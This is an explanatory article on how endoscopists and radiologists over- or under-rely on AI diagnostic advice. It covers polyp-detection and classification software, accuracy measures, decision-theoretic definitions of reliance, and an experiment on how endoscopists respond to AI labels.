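# When Doctors Rely Too Much or Too Little on AI Diagnostic Advice in Colonoscopy and Medical Imaging

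## How AI advises doctors during colonoscopy and image reading

Artificial intelligence (AI) software gives doctors diagnostic advice while they examine patients or read scans. In colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera, it draws boxes around growths that might turn into cancer, and some products also label the likely type of growth. In breast and chest imaging, it marks suspicious areas. The doctor makes the final decision and can ignore the software. Doctors over-rely on the advice when they give it more weight than its reliability warrants, and under-rely on it when they give it less.

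Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy. El-Mosalamy, Balaha and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* and judged detecting and classifying growths during colonoscopy to be the most clinically mature uses of AI in diagnosing bowel cancer.

### A colonoscopy from start to finish

Polyps are growths on the bowel lining that form small lumps or flat patches. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices. Its committee papers, *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025), describe who has a colonoscopy. Some people come because a screening test found blood in their stool, some because of symptoms, and others for regular surveillance because of earlier polyps, bowel disease or inherited risk. The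 day before the examination, the patient takes a strong laxative to empty the bowel.

The endoscopist (the doctor or other trained professional performing the examination) pushes a thin, flexible tube with a camera through the rectum and along the colon to the caecum, the pouch at the far end. They confirm that the camera has reached it by finding the opening of the appendix and the valve from the small bowel. According to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026), at least 95% of screening and surveillance examinations should reach the caecum, because an incomplete examination can miss growths.

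Endoscopists do most of their careful inspection while slowly withdrawing the tube, looking behind the folds as they go. *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Schoenfeld, 2024) reports that US specialist societies raised their target for the average withdrawal time in a normal examination from six minutes to eight in 2024, partly because randomised trials had shown that endoscopists find more precancerous polyps when they withdraw more slowly.

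When a polyp comes into view, the endoscopist holds the camera on it and judges its size, shape and type. Judging the type from appearance alone is called optical diagnosis. Dyes or coloured light can bring out the surface pattern and blood vessels to help with this. The endoscopist then usually removes the polyp, which carries some risk of bleeding or of perforating the bowel, and sends it to a laboratory. European guidance allows exceptions for tiny polyps, including leaving some in place near the rectum if the endoscopist is highly confident from their appearance that they are harmless.

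A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, and the patient may wait three weeks for the result. The findings also determine when the patient should be examined next. Schoenfeld notes that in the United States, the interval is ten years after a normal screening colonoscopy and seven to ten years after one or two small adenomas are found. British guidance recommends closer attention to patients with five or more premalignant polyps, or with two or more if at least one is advanced.

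### Polyp types and the adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a benign growth that can develop into bowel cancer. Doctors call it advanced if it measures at least 10 mm or contains finger-like (villous) tissue or severely abnormal cells. Most polyps are much smaller. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of 772 polyps removed at four Danish endoscopy centres were diminutive, meaning 5 mm or less. A clinical expert consulted for NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) said that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer.

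Serrated polyps have a saw-toothed outline under the microscope. Most are hyperplastic polyps, which pose a negligible risk when they are in the rectum or the neighbouring sigmoid colon. About a fifth are sessile serrated lesions, which can become cancer. These tend to be flat and pale with a cap of mucus, and they often lie in the part of the colon furthest from the rectum, so endoscopists easily overlook them. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, attribute 15–30% of bowel cancers to the serrated route. Pathologists can also misclassify these lesions, and when experts re-examine polyps that a colleague has called hyperplastic, they reclassify about 11% as sessile serrated lesions.

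Nobody can count the polyps that everyone missed, so health services judge endoscopists indirectly by their adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Health services use ADR because it predicts cancer risk. Jain and colleagues describe a large screening study in which patients of endoscopists with an ADR below 20% had a 10- to 12-fold higher risk of cancer before their next scheduled examination than patients of endoscopists with an ADR above 20%. In another large study, each one-percentage-point rise in ADR was associated with a 3% fall in that risk.

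The US target for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is now 35%, or 50% for people who come after a positive screening test, because adenomas are more common among them. An ADR from one group of patients is therefore a poor benchmark for an endoscopist who sees another. The ADR also records only whether the endoscopist found at least one adenoma in each patient. An endoscopist who finds one, becomes less careful and misses two more gets the same score as one who finds all three, and a 3 mm adenoma counts as much as a 20 mm one.

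Clinical experts told NICE that the link between adenoma detection rate (ADR) and cancer dates from before AI, when a rising ADR probably reflected better technique, which exposes more of the bowel lining. Software does not expose more lining, so an ADR gain from software may prevent fewer cancers than an equal gain from better technique.

### What the doctor sees on the screen

Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks where a lesion may be. The best-documented product is GI Genius. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, 2023), written by two employees of its developer, describes it in detail. A colonoscopy video runs at 50 to 60 images a second. The device sends one copy of the signal straight to the monitor and another to a neural network that searches each image for anything resembling a polyp. This takes about 10 milliseconds, and if the network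 finds something, a green box appears around it on the next image. Other products work similarly, though EndoScreener draws blue boxes and CAD EYE adds a sound.

Boxes appear and disappear on the screen as the view changes, and many are false. In 150 test recordings, the second version of the GI Genius detector averaged 106 false boxes per patient that lasted less than half a second, but fewer than two that lasted two seconds or more. A screen with no boxes is also advice, because it implies that nothing in view needs a closer look. That advice can be wrong if the network has missed a lesion, and it does not cover parts of the bowel that the camera never showed.

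Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) also labels the type of lesion. In GI Genius, the label appears beside the box once the endoscopist keeps a polyp steadily in view. One network classifies the polyp in each image, and another scores image quality so that the software can exclude blurred views. The software then takes a majority vote over the most recent images. The screen shows "analyzing" until there are enough images, then "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no-prediction".

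New images keep replacing old ones, so the label can change while the doctor watches. The software might label a polyp "non-adenoma" from one side and "adenoma" once the camera moves round it, and the endoscopist has to decide which view to trust more. It shows "no-prediction" when neither type has a majority. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh defend this as a design choice that lets the doctor see when the software's evidence is weak. Lagström and colleagues recorded "no-prediction" for 83 of their 772 polyps.

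The labels are also poorly suited to showing whether a polyp could become cancer, which is what the endoscopist needs to know. The version of GI Genius in these studies puts sessile serrated lesions, which can become cancer, in the same "non-adenoma" class as harmless hyperplastic polyps. A label that is correct by the software's definition can therefore lead the doctor to leave a lesion that should be removed. The software also applies this definition inconsistently. In the Danish study, it labelled 34 of 89 sessile serrated lesions without abnormal cells "non-adenoma" and 24 "adenoma", and made no prediction for 25.

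Unlike colonoscopy video, a standard screening mammogram consists of still X-ray images, two of each breast. The radiologist can enlarge a region, compare it with earlier years and come back to it later. The software typically outlines suspicious regions and scores each one, often with an overall score for the examination. If a region scores 45 out of 100, the radiologist still has to decide whether that is high enough to call the woman back, which a label would settle. The score does not necessarily mean a 45% chance of cancer. Chest X-ray software also marks locations. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one such detector, which US regulators cleared in September.

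### Measuring how good the advice is

Researchers score AI advice by comparing it with a reference standard, the result they treat as the truth. For polyp type, this is normally the pathologist's report. The counts below are invented and cover 200 polyps that a CADx system has labelled.

| | Laboratory: adenoma | Laboratory: not adenoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label "adenoma" | 108 | 20 | 128 |
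| AI label "non-adenoma" | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of adenomas that the software labels correctly, here 108 of 120, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other polyps that it labels correctly, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Doctors see the label before they know the polyp's true type, and predictive values tell them how often each label is correct. Of the 128 polyps labeled "adenoma", 108 are adenomas, a positive predictive value of 84%. Of the 72 labeled "non-adenoma", 60 are not adenomas, a negative predictive value of 83%.

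Predictive values depend on the proportion of polyps that are adenomas, so the same label from the software can deserve different amounts of trust in different clinics. Suppose that only 40 of the 200 polyps were adenomas and that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The software would then label 76 polyps as adenomas, 36 of them correctly. The positive predictive value would drop to 47%, and the negative predictive value would rise to 97%.

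Sensitivity and specificity also vary between studies. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh report a specificity of 87% for GI Genius working alone, and another study found 93% for diminutive polyps. In a Danish study, Lagström and colleagues measured 33% for diminutive polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, with a sensitivity of 93%. Under European standards, specificity should be at least 80% before doctors leave such polyps in place. The 33% figure excludes polyps without a label. When the researchers counted those as adenomas, on the assumption that doctors would remove them, specificity fell to 24%. Pathologists sometimes mistake tiny adenomas for normal tissue, which would make correct labels look wrong, but Lagström and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

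Detection is harder to score because the usual reference standard is an ordinary colonoscopy, which CADe is supposed to improve on. The score also depends on what counts as a detection. The second version of the GI Genius detector had a sensitivity of 100% when a box on a single image was enough, but 86.5% when the box had to appear no later than the average time at which five expert endoscopists spotted the polyp. The stricter figure is more useful because a box helps most when the doctor has not yet seen the polyp.

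### When the doctor sees the advice

Colonoscopy software nearly always gives its advice while the doctor is still looking. Innolitics' *EW10-EC02 Endoscopy Support Program*, a summary of a US regulatory record, describes one polyp detector as a "concurrent reading aid". Immediate advice suits a live examination because a polyp may be in view for only a moment, but it leaves researchers with no record of what the doctor would have concluded alone.

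Software can instead show its advice only after the doctor has finished a first reading, which the doctor can then revise. This is easy with a stored scan and possible, though awkward, during a colonoscopy. In *Complementary Roles of Artificial Intelligence and Disease-Specific Optical Diagnosis* (2026), a study of people with ulcerative colitis, endoscopists examined the bowel under two kinds of light and switched on the CAD EYE software only for the final withdrawal. Software used this way is a "second reader", but the term is applied loosely. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026) uses it for CADe and CADx, even though their output usually appears during the first and only look.

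AI can also read images independently of a doctor. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram, software can replace one of them, with a further review if the two results differ. In pathology, AI can sort cases before any pathologist has formed a view, which affects who examines a slide and how soon. Saridakis and colleagues describe a system that sent 98.9% of polyps with severely abnormal cells or cancer to specialist review and marked 83% of normal or low-grade ones as not needing priority.

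Many accuracy studies of CADx test the software on its own. NICE objected because NHS endoscopists would combine the software's label with their own judgment, and the combined accuracy can differ from the software's.

### Systems in clinical use in 2026

NICE assessed ten colonoscopy systems in March 2026. All ten offer CADe and four also offer CADx. NHS hospitals may use six of them (CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO) for detection over the next four years while the companies gather more evidence. This does not cover patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises cancer risk, because most trials excluded them. The NHS may use CADx only in research. NICE's verdict is more cautious than that of the survey by El-Mosalamy and colleagues, and the Danish results give some reason for the caution.

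The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised GI Genius in 2021. Other detectors have followed, including SKOUT, whose latest record in the Innolitics (2025) collection dates from December 2025. FDA conditions for a polyp detector, which Innolitics also reproduces, require the labelling to warn doctors not to over-rely on the device or use it to diagnose the type of lesion.

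## What counts as relying too much or too little

Appropriate reliance means weighting the software's advice in each case according to how reliable the advice and the doctor's own judgment are. Doctors over-rely when they give the advice more weight than this, and under-rely when they give it less. Researchers need this standard to judge whether a decision was a mistake, because an endoscopist who removes a polyp that the software has labelled "non-adenoma" may be ignoring good advice or may have noticed something the software cannot detect.

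Researchers can't directly observe how much weight a doctor gives AI advice, so in most experiments they count decisions. They classify accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. These counts are easy to collect but cruder than the definitions. For example, a radiologist who looks again at a region because the software scored it 45 out of 100, and then dismisses it, may have given the score the weight it deserved. The final report would look the same if the radiologist had ignored the score.

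### Trust, agreement and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because researchers can observe reliance but have to ask people about trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A radiologist with forty scans left to read may follow software they distrust because checking would take too long, and one who thinks highly of the software may still overrule it on a particular scan. A survey in which doctors say they trust a product is therefore weak evidence about what they do when its advice is wrong.

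Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because a doctor and a program can reach the same answer independently. The overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether doctors follow the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. All their decisions are correct if they overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but only a third are correct if they overrule it only when it is right.

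Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reading. Automation complacency is checking less because one believes a machine is also monitoring, and it typically leads the doctor to miss a lesion that the machine also missed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists both among the proposed causes of over-reliance. There are other causes too. For example, a trainee may accept a wrong label because they have never seen that type of polyp, and would have accepted the same error from a colleague. Some papers define the two terms differently. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) uses "automation bias" only for uncritical acceptance of false alarms and "automation complacency" only for uncritical acceptance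 of false reassurance.

Complacency is hard to detect from answers alone, because a doctor who searched carefully and missed a lesion gives the same answer as one who barely looked. The simulation study *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) avoids this problem by treating checking as a separate action with its own penalty. It measures over-reliance by how often simulated users act on AI output without checking, with more weight on severe cases. A clinical study would need a comparable measure, such as a record of where the doctor looked and for how long.

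Algorithm aversion is a distrust of algorithms that leads people to disregard some or, in the extreme case, all of their advice. It is one cause of under-reliance, and fatigue may be another. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, although all of it was sound and nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with what participants themselves thought and resolving the differences.

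### First judgment, advice and final judgment

Researchers can see what advice changes by asking a person for a judgment, showing the advice and then asking again. Schemmer and colleagues took this procedure from research on human advisers. The invented example below applies it to an endoscopist who judges whether each of 200 polyps is an adenoma. The software labels 168 of them correctly, and the endoscopist's first judgment is correct for 152.

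| First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | Polyps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Correct switch to the AI's answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Correct rejection of the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 132 | Agreement from the start |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Agreement from the start |

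The example has no cases of the two other possible combinations, in which the doctor and the software agree but the doctor then changes to the opposite answer.

Two rates summarise the first four rows. When the endoscopist was wrong and the advice was right, they switched for 24 of 36 polyps, a correct switching rate of 67%. When the endoscopist was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer for 15 of 20 polyps (75%) and switched for the rest, a wrong switching rate of 25%. Schemmer and colleagues call the 67% "relative AI reliance" and the 75% "relative self-reliance". Researchers need both because a doctor who accepts every label scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

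Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from software. In the group that saw no explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time and kept correct answers against wrong advice 72% of the time. In the group that also saw the words behind the software's verdict highlighted, participants switched to correct advice 39% of the time, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while the rate of keeping correct answers barely changed. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the difference in switching.

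Researchers have not agreed on whether to use these rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used them. Another ten used an older approach that counts every wrong final answer matching the AI as over-reliance. In the table, that approach would add the 12 polyps that the endoscopist and the software both got wrong from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments studied crowd workers or other lay people, so it is unclear how well the measures work for doctors.

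### Studies without a first judgment

A researcher who has only the advice and the final judgments can overestimate how often wrong advice changed the endoscopist's answer. Among the same 200 polyps, the software was wrong about 32, and the endoscopist's final answer matched it for 17 of those, or 53%. But the advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one for only five of the 17. The endoscopist would have been wrong about the other 12 without the advice.

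Correct advice raises the same problem. The endoscopist's final answer matched it for 156 of 168 polyps (93%), but for 132 of these the endoscopist's first judgment was already correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance "cannot be inferred" when the first judgment and the advice coincide. Researchers can't identify those cases unless they record the first judgment.

A comparison group working without AI solves part of the problem. If similar endoscopists working alone got 20 of those 32 polyps right and the aided group got 15 right, the aided group made five fewer correct diagnoses. That is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, especially if the researchers assigned the groups at random. But the comparison shows only the net change. The difference could come from five harmful changes of mind and no helpful ones, or from eight harmful changes and three helpful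 ones.

Asking for a first judgment also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that many real decisions include no such step. Colonoscopy with live advice is one example. As a compromise, Reverberi and colleagues had 21 endoscopists judge 504 polyp videos without AI labels and then again with labels at least two weeks later, and calculated four odds ratios from the differences. The delay makes people less likely to remember and defend their first answers. However, an endoscopist may judge the same video differently on another day for reasons unrelated to the software.

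### Judging the result or judging the decision

A doctor is 55% sure that a polyp is an adenoma. Software that is right about 85% of the time labels it "non-adenoma", and the doctor accepts the label. The laboratory then reports an adenoma. This is over-reliance by the outcome definition, because the doctor gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. It is probably appropriate reliance by the decision-theoretic definition, which depends on whether the doctor weighted the advice correctly given what they knew. The doctor was close to guessing, and the software had a much better record.

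Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, prefer the decision-theoretic standard, which they call "strategy-graded". They object that under the outcome definition nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result arrives. Two polyps could also look identical and receive identical labels, but only one might prove to be an adenoma. The outcome definition would then require the doctor to follow the advice for one and reject it for the other.

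Outcome counts can even be misleading about whether a doctor should follow software more or less often. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor follows it in 96. The doctor accepts nine of its ten errors and overrules it four times, three of them wrongly, so the doctor is right in 88 cases. Nine of the doctor's 12 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Yet always following the software would have given 90 correct answers. Unless the doctor gets better at choosing when to overrule the software, they would do better by overruling it less.

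In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite such contradictions as a reason to define reliance formally. They define it as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They compare this with the probability for an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. A person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often.

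They then divide the person's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two, they calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. When they applied this to an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants had followed the AI too often, but that most of their loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have done little to improve their scores.

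An intervention can also improve results without helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, and counted this as a gain in appropriate reliance. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If the AI is right more often than the person, following it more often will by itself increase the share of correct decisions.

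The hotel review experiment shows the opposite risk, that the outcome definition can overstate under-reliance. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, so its verdicts on the whole set were no better than coin tosses. Participants ignored correct advice in about 70% of the cases where it would have helped them, which counts as heavy under-reliance under that definition. But a participant who realized how uninformative the verdicts were would have had good reason to ignore them.

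The decision-theoretic definition is hard to apply in practice because researchers have to establish what the person knew. Fok and Weld list several kinds of knowledge that could count, including the AI's past accuracy, the features of the case and the kind of recommendation the AI has made. The choice matters in colonoscopy. An endoscopist who knows that the "non-adenoma" class in GI Genius includes sessile serrated lesions has reason to doubt that the label means "harmless" when a polyp looks like such a lesion. The AI's good average record would not excuse leaving the polyp in place. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average.

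Outcome counts are still useful, and most medical studies report them. They are most convincing as evidence of over-reliance when doctors can reliably diagnose the same cases without AI, because the images contain enough information for doctors to notice the AI's error. When most doctors would misdiagnose a case without AI, accepting a wrong label may have been the best decision available.

### How far a label should change the doctor's mind

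Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the weight that a label deserves. Suppose an endoscopist thinks there is a 60% chance that a polyp is an adenoma. Software with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% labels it "non-adenoma". Out of 100 such polyps, 60 are adenomas, and the software wrongly labels 15% of them "non-adenoma", which makes nine. The other 40 are not adenomas, and it correctly labels 85% of them, which makes 34. Of the 43 polyps with this label, nine are adenomas:

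0.60 × 0.15 / (0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.85) = 0.09 / 0.43 ≈ 21%

The endoscopist should therefore lower the estimated chance of an adenoma from 60% to 21%. Staying near 60% would be under-reliance, and dropping to 2% would be over-reliance, even though 21% and 2% both lead to the diagnosis "not an adenoma". For the doctor who was 55% sure, the same calculation gives an 18% chance of adenoma, so accepting the label as the diagnosis would be wrong in 18% of such cases and rejecting it would be wrong in 82%.

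The calculation assumes that, among polyps of the same true type, the software is equally likely to be right whatever the endoscopist thinks. This is often doubtful because both work from the same video, and a blurred view or an unusual surface can mislead both. An endoscopist who is only 60% sure is probably looking at a difficult polyp, and the software may do worse on difficult polyps than it does on average.

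Suppose the software's sensitivity and specificity are only 65% on polyps that leave endoscopists this unsure. A "non-adenoma" label then lowers the probability of adenoma from 60% to about 45%, not 21%. An "adenoma" label, which agrees with the endoscopist, should also count for less. It would raise the probability to 74%, compared with 89% if the software kept its 85% accuracy. In the extreme case, the software responds only to the feature that the endoscopist has already taken into account, so its label adds no information and changing the 60% would count the same evidence twice.

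Few endoscopists could do this arithmetic during an examination, and endoscopists seldom know how accurate the software is on the kind of polyp they are looking at. Researchers can still use the calculation as a benchmark if they have recorded the doctor's confidence, as well as the answer, before the advice. Later experiments use it to identify errors in how radiologists update their beliefs.

### When disregarding the label is the right decision

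After revising the probability, the endoscopist still has to decide whether to remove the polyp. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving an adenoma in place is nine times as bad as removing a harmless polyp. If p is the probability of adenoma, leaving the polyp has an expected harm of 9 × p and removing it has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 10%, so removal is better at any higher probability.

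In the example with independent sources, the label lowered the probability of adenoma from 60% to 21%. This is still above the 10% threshold, so even after giving the label full weight, the endoscopist should remove the polyp, as they would have done without the software. If the laboratory finds no adenoma, a study that records only whether the endoscopist removed the polyp will count this as rejecting correct advice.

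The label would change the decision here only if the software's sensitivity and specificity were both above about 93%, or if the endoscopist were less suspicious to begin with. If both were 85%, a "non-adenoma" label would bring the probability of an adenoma below 10% only if it started below about 39%.

The ratio of nine to one is only an illustration. Reasonable doctors could choose a lower one for tiny polyps, which rarely become cancer. If a missed adenoma were only three times as bad as a needless removal, the threshold for removal would be 25%, and the endoscopist who put the chance of an adenoma at 21% should leave the polyp alone. Two endoscopists could therefore give the label the same weight and arrive at the same estimate, but treat the patient differently because they disagree about how bad each error is.

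Experiments that ask only for a diagnosis do not entirely avoid the problem, because doctors may lean towards the safer answer. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that this is why experts accepted wrong "adenoma" labels more often than non-experts did. To separate caution from over-reliance, researchers would have to ask doctors for a probability as well as a diagnosis.

### When advice helps overall

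Doctors who sometimes rely too much on AI advice can still do better with it than without it. Schemmer and colleagues regard reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The endoscopist in the table meets that standard. The advice misled them five times and they ignored useful advice 12 times, but they were right about 171 polyps with advice, compared with 152 without it and 168 for the software alone.

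A short formula gives the net effect of advice on accuracy:

net effect = a·g − (1 − a)·l

Here a is the AI's accuracy. The gain, g, is how much more often doctors are right with advice than without it when the AI is right. The loss, l, is how much less often they are right with advice when the AI is wrong. In the table, a is 0.84, g is 24 out of 168 (about 0.14) and l is 5 out of 32 (about 0.16). The net effect is 0.12 − 0.025, an increase of 9.5 percentage points, which corresponds to the 19 additional correct diagnoses.

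Wrong advice can lower doctors' accuracy much more than correct advice raises it, because doctors are often right already when the AI is right, and wrong answers from the AI can overturn many correct ones. Suppose correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points (g = 0.10) and wrong advice lowers it by 30 (l = 0.30). The advice breaks even when the AI's accuracy, a, equals l / (g + l), or 75%. An AI that is right in 85% of cases would raise doctors' overall accuracy by four percentage points, but one that is right in 70% would lower it by two.

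The break-even point depends on the doctors and the mix of cases. Software can exceed it in one clinic and fall short in another, as suggested by the low specificity Lagström and colleagues measured for tiny polyps in the lower bowel. A doctor's g and l can also change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly accurate systems, so better software may make errors rarer but increase the loss from each one that remains.

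The formula also treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful. Suppose advice spares eight patients a needless removal and causes the endoscopist to leave one adenoma behind. The number of correct diagnoses rises by seven, but if a missed adenoma is nine times as bad as a needless removal, the advice has done slightly more harm than good.

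## How endoscopists weigh AI advice on polyp type

A CADx label helps only if endoscopists respond well to it both when it is right and when it is wrong. Reverberi and colleagues measured both responses by having 21 endoscopists diagnose the same 504 polyps from video twice, first without AI labels and then with them.

### How the experiment worked

Ten of the endoscopists were experts, with at least five years of colonoscopy experience and practice in judging polyps under coloured light. The other eleven had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. All 21 worked in Austria, Israel, Japan, Portugal or Spain, and watched the videos on a website at their own pace. Each video came from a real colonoscopy and showed one polyp whose type a laboratory had determined.

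In the first session, GI Genius drew its green box around the polyp but gave no label. The endoscopists chose between adenoma, hyperplastic polyp, sessile serrated lesion, carcinoma and "uncertain", and rated their confidence from very low to very high. To match the software's two classes, the researchers counted carcinomas as adenomas and sessile serrated lesions as non-adenomas. Mistaking a sessile serrated lesion for a harmless hyperplastic polyp therefore counted as correct, so the accuracy figures leave out one of the more dangerous mistakes.

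In the second session, the endoscopists saw each polyp again at least two weeks later, with a label beside the box that could change as the video played. They answered the same questions and also reported what they took the software's overall classification to be and how confident it seemed. They received no feedback on which answers were right.

### What the four odds ratios mean

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An endoscopist who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. Each odds ratio below is the odds in the second session divided by the odds in the first, so a value of 1 means the labels made no difference.

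| Odds ratio | What it compares | All | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Odds of giving the same diagnosis as the AI | 3.05 | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| Accuracy | Odds of a correct diagnosis, all polyps | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Effectiveness | Odds of a correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| Safety | Odds of a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

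Endoscopists' odds of agreeing with the software tripled once they could see its labels, as measured by the influence ratio. This ratio compares their diagnoses in both sessions with the same labels, to account for polyps on which they would have agreed anyway. The effectiveness and safety ratios show that correct labels helped and wrong labels did harm.

In the study by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists were right 76.8% of the time without AI labels and 80.2% with them, or about 104 correct diagnoses with AI for every 100 without it. Reverberi and colleagues explain the odds ratio for accuracy as seven correct diagnoses with AI for every five without it, but that treats odds as if they were frequencies.

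The researchers also conclude that endoscopists could tell good labels from bad ones, because correct labels multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 while wrong labels divided them by only 1.85 (1 divided by 0.54). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because endoscopists working alone have very different accuracy on the polyps the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose they are right about 85% of the first group and 40% of the second. Multiplying the odds by the effectiveness ratio (3.48) would raise the 85% to 95%, and multiplying them by the safety ratio (0.54) would lower the 40% to 26%. In this example, a wrong label reduces accuracy more than a correct label improves it, and endoscopists do better overall with the AI only because most of its labels are correct.

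Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the safety ratio would stay above 0.3, and it did. This was a lenient test, because endoscopists who classified about half of these polyps correctly on their own could have dropped to 23% correct and the prediction would still have held.

### How confidence affected switching

The endoscopists' confidence ratings are better evidence that they were selective. Introzzi, Zonca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enhancing human-AI collaboration*, a review from the same research group, that combining two opinions well requires knowing what each party thinks, how sure each is about this case, and how accurate each has been on similar cases. People often lack some of this information and tend to overrate their own judgment.

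The endoscopists in the experiment could tell reasonably well when they were likely to be right. Without the software's labels, they were correct in 64% of the diagnoses they made with very low confidence and 85% of those they made with very high confidence. They could also judge the reliability of the software, GI Genius, although it displays no confidence score. Its labels were correct 67% of the time when endoscopists thought its confidence was very low and 91% of the time when they thought it was very high. Reverberi and colleagues believe that the endoscopists judged this by how steadily one label stayed on the screen and how often "no-prediction" appeared.

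Endoscopists' first diagnosis conflicted with the AI label in 1,524 cases, and they switched to the AI's answer in 69% of them. They switched far more often when the AI seemed confident, in 28% of cases when its confidence seemed very low, 44% when low, 83% when high and 89% when very high. Their own confidence mattered much less. They switched in about 70% of cases when they had very low confidence in their first diagnosis and 60% when they had very high confidence.

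The direction of these effects fits the Bayesian benchmark, but Reverberi and colleagues did not calculate how often endoscopists should have switched. The 60% figure is a little surprising because diagnoses made with very high confidence were right about as often as the AI's labels, so on average there was little reason to favor either.

The contrast between the two kinds of confidence may arise partly because the researchers asked about them at different times. Endoscopists rated their own confidence at least two weeks before they saw the label, but rated the AI's confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis. Someone who has just adopted a label may describe it as more convincing than they found it at first.

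Some switches also had nothing to do with the AI. Endoscopists sometimes change their minds when they watch a difficult clip a second time, and if they disagreed with the AI at first, a change between "adenoma" and "non-adenoma" brings them into agreement with it. The experiment had no group that watched the videos twice without labels, so it couldn't measure how often this happens. The problem affects the four odds ratios less because they cover all the relevant polyps, including those on which a random change of mind leads away from the AI's answer.

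### Experts and non-experts

The labels helped non-experts more, largely because non-experts had more room to improve. *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* (Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues, 2022) tested the same software on videos from the same clinical study. Unaided experts classified 82.2% of polyps correctly and unaided non-experts 74.9%, compared with 84.8% for the software when it gave an answer. In the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, non-experts with labels performed about as well as experts without them. The experts' gain from the labels was small, with a confidence interval for the accuracy ratio of 1.01 to 1.30.

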